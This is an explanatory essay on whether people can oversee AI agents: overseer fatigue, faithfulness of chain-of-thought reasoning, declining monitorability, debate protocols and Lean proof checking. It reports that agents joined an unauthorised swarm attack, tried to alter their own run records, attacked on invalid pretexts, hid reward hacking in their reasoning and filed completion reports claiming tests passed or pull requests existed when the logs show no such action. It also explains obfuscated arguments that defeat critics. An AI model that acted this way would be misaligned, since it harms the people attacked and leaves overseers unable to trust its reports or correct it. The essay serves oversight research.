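Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a point the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. When a machine does the routine work, its operator loses practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is poorly prepared to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which are also the hardest.

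The argument about AI agents is that people who approve one harmless action after another stop examining them, and that people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill they would need to judge it. Newcomers may never acquire that skill. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired overseers could also end up rewarding confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next model harder to oversee.

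The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by more than two thirds within a single session, which supports the claim about attention. Some of that drop could have another cause if, for example, the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were also the ones who worked fastest.

The evidence for lost skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on earlier automation, studies of people who use AI for writing and other work, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. None of the experiments on agents described here followed overseers for months. In the Python study, people improved, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had failed. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often when they did check.

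Some of that improvement may come from ordinary practice, and some participants said they had started to suspect traps. Still, the improvement suggests that overseeing need not wear people down if they find out what they missed, which most overseers don't. When the shop's employee approves a double payment, she gets no notice of the mistake, so her next hundred approvals feel just as justified to her.

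If skill does fade, the consequences could be serious, because programming ability helped distinguish people who caught silent defects from those who missed them. A company might replace its programmers with overseers, see good results for a year or two, and then find that nobody on staff can think of a test that would reveal such a defect.

### Whether the limit is contingent

An optimist can reply that people failed with poor displays, no training and too many prompts, all of which can change. The best support comes from *From Review to Reuse*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026). Their program turns an agent's finished run into a graph, with a box for each operation and lines showing which results fed into which later steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed its task. They were right in 7 of 23 sessions with an ordinary chat display, which showed a progress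 list and the result, and in 15 of 23 when they also had the graph.

This is a large improvement, but every run in the study contained an error, so anyone the graph made more suspicious would have scored better. The study couldn't measure how many good runs such a person would reject. It also compared the graph with a display that showed very little of the process, so we can't conclude that a graph works better than a full trace.

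The results varied by task. When the agent never wrote the third of three lists, the graph lacked a whole branch, and all five people who had the graph noticed. In another task, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out duplicates, so the graph lacked a connection between two steps. Only two of the six people with the graph spotted this, and nobody with the chat display did. The shop's double payment is the same kind of fault, but it would be harder to spot because one of the two steps would also be missing from the graph.

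People who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose how to check, so the more capable ones may simply have been more likely to compare sources.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays are necessary but think they won't be enough. They argue that explanations rely on the same abilities that wear away, and can make people trust a system more than it deserves. Confidence rose among people who missed errors with the new web-agent interface, which fits that worry. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions instead of returning pages for a user to judge, and are changing faster than people can adjust.

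Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that go beyond changing what the overseer sees on screen. An overseer could write down a decision before seeing the agent's, or review related actions as a batch. An employer could rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves a run doesn't benefit from approving it. It could also plant known errors to test whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adopting and testing these measures together, and they acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

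Planted errors look especially useful because they measure what share of faults a reviewer catches, which the approval rate doesn't. Suppose the shop mixes 40 invented double payments into the runs its employee reviews in a week, and she catches 16. Her true rate for such faults is probably between a quarter and a little over half. She also learns which ones she missed, and that kind of feedback seemed to help in the Python study. However, the shop can only plant faults it has already thought of.

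So the limit depends largely on the circumstances, since people's success rates vary widely with the display, skill, feedback and the number of prompts. No study has combined the remedies, so how much success rates could improve is unknown. Even in the more successful conditions, each tested singly, people missed a third or more of the faults: 8 of 23 with the graph, 4 of 10 with the debugger, and 43% of the silent defects among advanced programmers. All of these runs were short enough for a person to study from beginning to end.

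Staff time also limits the remedies. People who caught a silent defect took almost twice as long as those who missed it. If careful reading doubled the shop's two minutes per refund, reading every trace would occupy about 34 people instead of 17, and they would also need breaks, rotation and practice. The shop could have people read traces this carefully for only a small share of its refunds, and a program would have to choose which ones.

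## Whether the written steps are the ones that produce the behaviour

Both the program that picks refund traces for review and the person who reads them rely mostly on the agent's own text. In step 5 of the coffee-machine refund, the agent gave sound reasons for paying. If it would have paid anyway, because the shop's standing instructions push it to settle complaints quickly, step 5 could read the same. Every fact in it would be true, but the shop's employee would still be wrong about why the agent paid.

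### How text and behaviour come apart

A model can do short calculations without writing out the steps, so when asked for 7 × 8 it can simply answer 56. If the user then asks how it got the answer, it can write out seven eights and add them up, although it may not have calculated it that way.

A model can also write reasons that did not affect its decision. It learned to write by predicting human text, where a refund decision usually comes with a sensible argument about the refund policy. The model will tend to produce such an argument whether or not the argument affects the payment.

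These doubts apply to the reasoning and any closing report, because the model writes both. A reader has to check them against something else to find out whether they are accurate. But the scaffold records each tool call and its result, so the payment at step 6 really happened.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving a model a reason to choose an answer and checking whether its written steps mention that reason. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that reasoned in writing only when asked to. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. In both studies, models often followed the hint but gave other reasons for their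 answer.

In a hypothetical example, a model picks C on 10 of 100 questions without the hint and on 60 with it, so the hint accounts for about 50 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those, it omits what changed the answer in the other 35. A reader of a single trace would miss this, as with the swapped nationalities in the loan experiment.

Researchers can count omissions only of things they planted, so the 35 in 50 figure wouldn't be a rate for ordinary use. A model may also mention the hint without having relied on it. Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no work, so the model didn't need to write about the hint to use it, which makes this close to the worst case for faithfulness.

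### When a task is too hard to do unwritten

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative without being fully faithful, provided the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps. Some of the calculation then has to pass through the text, even if the text leaves other things out.

Hints can also test this if using them takes work, such as when a hint gives the answer only as the remainder of a long division. Emmons and colleagues had found that unfaithfulness occurs mostly on easy tasks, and Dhoot repeated their work on 11 models from six families. Simple hints raised the rate at which models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint well above the baseline, but hints that required computation barely raised it. Presumably the models had to write out the computation to use those hints.

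We can measure how informative the text is more directly by giving it to a monitor and seeing how much it helps. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a hidden side task while working on an ordinary one, as a stand-in for sabotage. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, monitors that could read its reasoning as well as its actions had a catch rate more than 50 percentage points higher than monitors that saw only its actions. GPT-5's reasoning may have left out a good deal, but it often contained enough to reveal the side task.

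The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this could be partly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. If so, an overseer who receives summaries from a supplier may lose much of the benefit, even if the summaries are easier to read than the original.

The argument from difficulty gives the shop no assurance that step 5 played any part in the payment. Applying a 30-day rule to a €180 coffee machine is easy, and a current model could very likely do it without writing anything. The argument applies to elaborate misbehaviour, and it depends on how hard a task must be before a model can't do it without writing out the steps.

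### How much now fits inside the layers

AISI measured where that limit lies by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for a person, not of how long the model took.

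A person would normally write a page or more of working in 40 minutes. The argument from difficulty still holds for harder tasks, but it covers much less than it did a year ago. How much less depends on how well mathematics represents other work. Planning to break into a company's network involves guessing how other people have set it up, and the mathematics results don't show how much of that a model could do without writing out its steps.

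OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. It uses two proxies for how easy a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. One thing that predicts unwritten reasoning is *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens in a sample, then

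$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that the lower a model's perplexity after its first stage of training, on general text, the better it reasons without writing out its steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, presents evidence from several sources that supports the same conclusion.

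Developers can't easily get the improvement without the side effect, because predicting text well is the whole aim of that first stage.

The argument that long calculations have to pass through the text also depends on the model's architecture, because it assumes that the calculation runs through the layers once for each token. A *looped transformer* runs it through the same layers several times before choosing a token. With 100 layers and four loops, a model could carry out up to 400 dependent stages of calculation between written tokens, instead of 100. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. That might explain part of the jump from 6 minutes to 40, though AISI's figures alone can't separate the effect of the design from that of everything else that changed.

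OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This control was low when OpenAI first measured it in March 2026.

OpenAI acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect, since a model that can reason silently may still write everything down out of habit. But more direct evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, OpenAI had found most leading models fairly easy to monitor and saw no sign that reinforcement learning was making them harder to monitor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the developer's own report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

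### What happens when training can see the reasoning

The loan experiment left open whether penalising what a model writes in its reasoning makes it hide things. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon that also bears on this question. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model's reasoning affected its reward. The researchers looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task.

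The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Over the same period, features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have admitted to about 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. A developer who counted admissions would conclude that hacking had fallen slightly, when it had risen by about a quarter.

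In a comparable run where training no longer scored the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is better evidence than the loan experiment because the comparison isolates the effect of training pressure on the written reasoning. It supports the warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding acceptable reasoning may produce reasoning that only looks acceptable. But this is one small run, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale model.

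### Oversight that depends on today's models

In May 2026, before most of these results, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked in *Loss of Oversight* what AI oversight relies on and whether it will last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They considered five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal workings, the way it stores memories, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes effectively.

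Taylor, speaking personally, was fairly positive at the time, because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, for instance by reading the chain of thought or because the system admitted it. But Taylor thought this might be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. By December, AISI's testing suggested that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", in the words of Taylor and colleagues.

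This kind of oversight is contingent in the everyday sense, since it depends on facts about current models that may stop being true. Philosophers of simulation use the word for opacity that people could remove, which makes it mildly encouraging there, but applied to readability it is a warning. The shop could keep the same scaffold, logs and attentive employee and still lose its view of the agent's reasoning when its supplier replaces the model.

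*Loss of Oversight*, which is mainly addressed to developers, recommends that they track and publish changes in the properties oversight relies on, design systems to preserve those properties, and invest in newer techniques as a fallback. draganover similarly wants every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written steps.

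According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What the traces showed in the 2026 incidents

Actual misbehaviour in 2026 provides a different kind of evidence, because investigators could read what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

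Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 separate agents found the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Each set aside its own task. They produced more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The record was informative enough for the investigators to reconstruct how the agents organised themselves, and they also gave an account of the agents' motives. Many agents took part purely to help other agents, and another motive was to gain knowledge and capabilities.

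The same record was much less useful for stopping the attack. The agents reached the files they were after, and had mostly stopped by the time they lost access. Reading 70,000 entries at 30 seconds each takes about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, and the agents wrote them in under a week. So people could eventually explain why the run went wrong, which is one part of meaningful oversight, but not in time to change the outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that there are not yet good ways to understand or oversee what such swarms are doing.

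Agents running on GPT-6 Astra, the model with the less revealing chain of thought, also tried to alter records of their own runs. According to 凤凰网, their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its reasoning. A model's reasoning can therefore become harder to monitor on average and still be readable in some of the most serious cases. It is hard to judge from a few incidents how long this will last.

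AISI's own incident raises a different problem from missing reasoning. In the reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 often wrote out its invalid argument that the targets were simulated, and an overseer could check that argument against the facts and reject it.

It is less clear whether the argument caused the attacks. If the model attacked only because it believed the targets were simulated, it should have held back whenever it recognised real people. In the reruns it often attacked anyway, even where it could say, if asked, that the harm would be real. The argument therefore looks more like an excuse than a reason, although a model's answer to a direct question may not match the assumptions it acted on during the run. The text was still worth reading, because a bad argument for doing something harmful is a warning even if it didn't cause the action.

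### What agents report after the work

Most people who use agents don't read the reasoning, but the message the agent writes when it has finished. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with logs of what agents had done in 5,851 real programming sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The scaffold, not the model, wrote the logs.

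A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action that had taken place. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

A summary doesn't need to mention all 59 actions, so a low figure isn't a fault in itself. It is more troubling that the figure is such a weak guide to whether the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. Nearly all of the reports mention few of the actions, so a reader can't tell from such a report that something went wrong.

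The claims are often hard to support from the logs. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log shows only searches through the test files. In another it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to add code to a project), but the log contains no such action. Human coders looked for supporting actions behind 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and found them for 36. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so this result doesn't give an overall rate of false claims. The language model that judged the same claims accepted 66. Its leniency is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave this checking to a model, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich refused to draw conclusions from its verdicts.

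They also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. Agents dropped about 28% of the steps they had planned. Let $P$ be the sequence of action types in the plan, $L$ the sequence in the log and $R$ the sequence in the report. $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that occurs in both of two records in the same order, with gaps allowed. The study measures how far the work departed from the plan, and whether the report is closer to the plan than to the log, as

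$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)-\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a change and run the tests. It reads the file and writes the change, but then writes another change instead of running the tests. It reports that it read the file, wrote the change and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps occur in the log, so $\text{Div}$ is 1/3. The report matches all of the plan and two thirds of the log, so $\text{Rep}$ is also 1/3. A positive $\text{Rep}$ means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

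The median of $\text{Rep}$ across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But $\text{Rep}$ rose with $\text{Div}$, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the log when agents kept to their plans, but tended to resemble the original plan when agents abandoned it.

Part of this pattern is built into the definitions. If the whole plan occurs in the log in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan also occur in the log in that order, so $\text{Rep}$ can't be above zero. In general, $\text{Rep}$ can't exceed $\text{Div}\times|P|/|R|$, so its upper limit rises as the work departs further from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the limit. The drift towards the plan may well be real, since a higher limit permits high values but doesn't produce them, but the correlation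 probably overstates it.

The measures are also coarse, since they sort all actions into only six types. A search typed at the command line can count as the same type as running a test, so $\text{Rep}$ could miss the false report about the tests. All the sessions are programming work, and 83% of them use Anthropic's Claude Code.

Even so, the study is a reason for caution about treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did, as Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers often did. A report may resemble the plan because the agent followed it or because the report leaves out where the agent departed from it, and only the log can show which.

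Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays should mark any claim about a result, such as "all tests pass", when the log contains no action that checked it. This would flag a claim about tests that nobody ran, but not the shop agent's claim that there was "no refund on record", because the agent did check a database, though one that leaves out store credits.

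## Whether a long chain can be checked without anyone grasping it whole

Suppose the log confirms everything an agent wrote about its work, and a careful reader judges 99 in 100 of its steps correctly. That accuracy is good enough for most purposes when the task is a six-step refund, but it may be nearly worthless for a run of several hundred steps, because the chances of error add up.

### How doubt accumulates

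David Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 book, applies this thought to arithmetic. The rules of addition are certain, but people make mistakes applying them, so a merchant who adds a long column of figures is only probably right about the total. Hume then shortens the column to just two numbers. If that small sum were certain, every other small sum would be too, and so would the total, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts". He concludes that even the small sum is only probable.

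In modern terms, if a chain has $n$ steps, each wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

For 500 steps at 99% each, this is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, or less than 1%.

Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Readers' errors are rarely independent. Someone who misunderstands the refund policy will misjudge every step that applies it, so the errors cluster and more chains contain none. In the extreme case, where a reader misjudges either all 500 steps or none, 99% of chains are free of error. A reader who is right on 99% of single steps could therefore get through almost any share of whole chains without error, from 0 to 99%.

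The formula also leaves out rechecking. Hume noticed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more still when their friends approve it. Suppose a second reader catches nine in ten of the errors that the first one missed. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all 500 are right rises to 61%. A third reader who does equally well raises it to 95%. But rechecking works only if the readers miss different errors.

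Hume went on to argue that people who estimate how often they go wrong should doubt that estimate too, then doubt their doubt, and so on until nothing remains of the original belief. He thought human nature prevents anyone from actually reaching that point. Millican, in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, replies that reason doesn't oblige us to keep repeating the doubt. That seems right for overseers as well. They need to check the checker only when they have a particular reason to suspect it.

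### Sending a critic to look for the flaw

A reader with little time can check a random sample of the steps. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a reader who checks ten will find it one time in ten. If 20 are false, a sample of ten will include at least one about nine times in ten. So sampling works for arguments whose conclusions still hold despite a few errors, but works badly when a single error would invalidate the conclusion.

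In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second model to search for flaws. In a *debate*, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which one won. If the attacking model has located a flaw, it can identify which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half. Seven such choices narrow 100 steps to one, and the judge has to rule only on that step.

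*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A critic says that one function returns a wrong value. A defender traces through the function, and the critic objects to a single call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. A judge can look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

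*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's whole argument, written out in steps a person can check, can be far too long for the model to produce, even when the reasoning is short in a form the model itself can follow. Debate, a more complex plan than writing everything out, was meant to let people trust such an argument after seeing only a small part of it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

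The hope depended on the critic knowing where to look. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate in 2020 with people as judges and as debaters arguing about physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses along the way. For example, a dishonest debater could make a series of claims that were each true but misleading together. They therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported as a whole, so that the critic could attack the way the steps were joined.

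They had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. In these, every step looks plausible, at least one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest critic may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to the mistake.

Such arguments are easy to build in formal logic. Let $F$ be the false answer. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. The debater then supports each claim with two more, built the same way around another uncertain statement. There are now four claims, and each is equally likely to be the one false claim. After seven rounds there are 128, and each is more than 99% likely to be true.

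Prime numbers provide an example where the critic is certain of the answer. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and for some numbers nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number, the product of two huge primes, is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. The critic knows that one is false, but would have to find the factor to say which.

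Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool many judges, because it looks so different from an honest argument. They were more worried by their physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. Honest arguments about these problems were also long and delicate. Some had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument had been written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of some small claim to favour the honest side. So whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who says it is probably sound, and a critic who says it probably contains a mistake.

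The honest critic could try to persuade the judge that this kind of argument hides mistakes. But the critic may know this only from having seen many examples, which is hard to put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

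### Estimating where the flaw is

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, a prover defends an answer, and the critic, called the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true but no longer has to find the mistake.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a starting reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
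2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it, and says whether the estimator's figure for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for each combination of them.
4. A random draw from these probabilities supplies provisional answers, which make the claim either true or false. The prover gains if the estimator's earlier figure was off in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was off in the other.
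5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. In the last round, the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's ruling replaces the random draw.

Let $\hat p$ be the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. Let $s$ be 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right, and let $z$ be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The prover's reward for the round is proportional to

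$$s\,(z-\hat p)$$

and the estimator loses the same amount.

For simplicity, suppose the prover presents the claims about all 100 ranges at once. The estimator assumes that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives every claim a probability of 99%. If the prover picks a range and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high would do no better. To gain on average, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor. It doesn't get the starting reward either, since the estimator gave "prime" a probability of zero, so the argument fails even though the estimator hasn't found the false claim.

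An estimator might also cheat by casting doubt on a sound argument. An honest prover responds by repeatedly choosing the subclaim where the estimator is furthest from the truth. The estimator either keeps casting doubt until a person rules against it, or switches to honest estimates that are inconsistent with its earlier ones, in which case the prover is rewarded for the difference. Rewards grow each round, so this gain outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

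Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. On nearly all questions, a prover that answers honestly and can answer every subclaim earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And for any prover at all, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold its average to

$$\frac{P}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $P$ is the share of questions the prover gets right and $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is right 60% of the time can thus expect little more than 60% of what an honest one is sure of, which gives training a reason to favour honesty.

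The number $\rho$ measures an argument's *stability*, or how much small doubts about its subclaims can affect its conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. If 50 of those 200, picked at random, turn out to be worthless and count against the drug, only 150 of the 300 still support it, which is not a majority. Each of the 200 had a one-in-four chance of being picked, but the conclusion was certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

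In a chain of 100 necessary steps, changing one at random is enough to break the chain. Each step has a one-in-100 chance of being picked, so $\rho$ is 100. Splitting the chain in half at each round doesn't help. Each split has a $\rho$ of only 2, but a chain of 128 steps needs seven splits. With $d$ rounds, training needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates before it gets a useful signal, and $2^7$ is 128, so this is no better than sending the judge to a random step each time.

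The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, but the method also rejects some true conclusions, because a prover may have only an unstable argument for them. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, and one factor in it is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present no experiments, so it is unknown whether real models trained this way would behave as the theorem describes.

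Their own paper is an example of how hard long arguments are to check. The main theorem in the original preprint contained a mistake that came from how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

### Trials with human judges

The most direct recent evidence about ordinary debate comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In experiments with 507 participants, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When people instead questioned a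 single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of judges voted after the debate, with more weight given to confident members. Discussing the debate before voting did not raise accuracy further. Among weaker models acting as judges, some improved after a debate and others got worse.

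*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had already reported a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while advice from a single model lowered it slightly.

These gains are real but modest, and they depend partly on the comparison. In Carro and colleagues' study, the single model argued for the false statement half the time because the researchers told it to. A user would normally ask a model what it thinks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared assisted forms of oversight with asking a model in this way, and found that they had no overall advantage in either of its two studies. Its authors knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten simply consulting a leading model.

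The trials also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues' debaters each had three turns of at most 100 words, too few for a hundred-step argument with one hidden mistake. The debaters were also less capable than the systems people might soon face. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

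### When a machine checks every step

Mathematicians can get around the problem by having a machine check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its *kernel* is the small program that checks them.

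In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. No person could have read their work as they produced it, but this wasn't necessary because the result came with a proof that Lean, a proof-checking program, had checked. Any mistakes the agents made along the way don't matter if the finished proof passes.

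Checking each step is enough to check the whole here, because a chain of valid steps is itself valid and the kernel checks every one. Hume's doubt grows with length when the checker is a person, who may tire and can slip at any line. The kernel applies the same few rules the same way every time, so the doubt that remains is mostly about that one program, and it is not much greater for 13 million lines than for 500.

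The program that checks a proof can be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. An independently written checker also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version in use had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

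Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction. De Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that bugs in the software that builds and runs con-leche could still cause problems. The official kernel also checked the consistency proof, so trusting that proof means relying on the official kernel. But users can now have several kernels check the same proof, and a false theorem would have to get past all of them. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

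### What the checked statement means

The kernel establishes that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to make sure that it proves the intended theorem. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about the equation

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

In the Lean version, no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is weaker than its author meant is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it even though the proof doesn't establish what the author intended.

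A person who knows Lean can usually compare a short statement with the intended one, but some statements are long. The system behind a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, relied on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had managed to prove it.

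Sometimes it is easy to see that a formal check doesn't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code came with 290 of the results, and for about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

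The Xena Project post recommends asking four questions about any such code, covering the statement, whether the code runs, which axioms it uses and whether another kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website that asked these questions about 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

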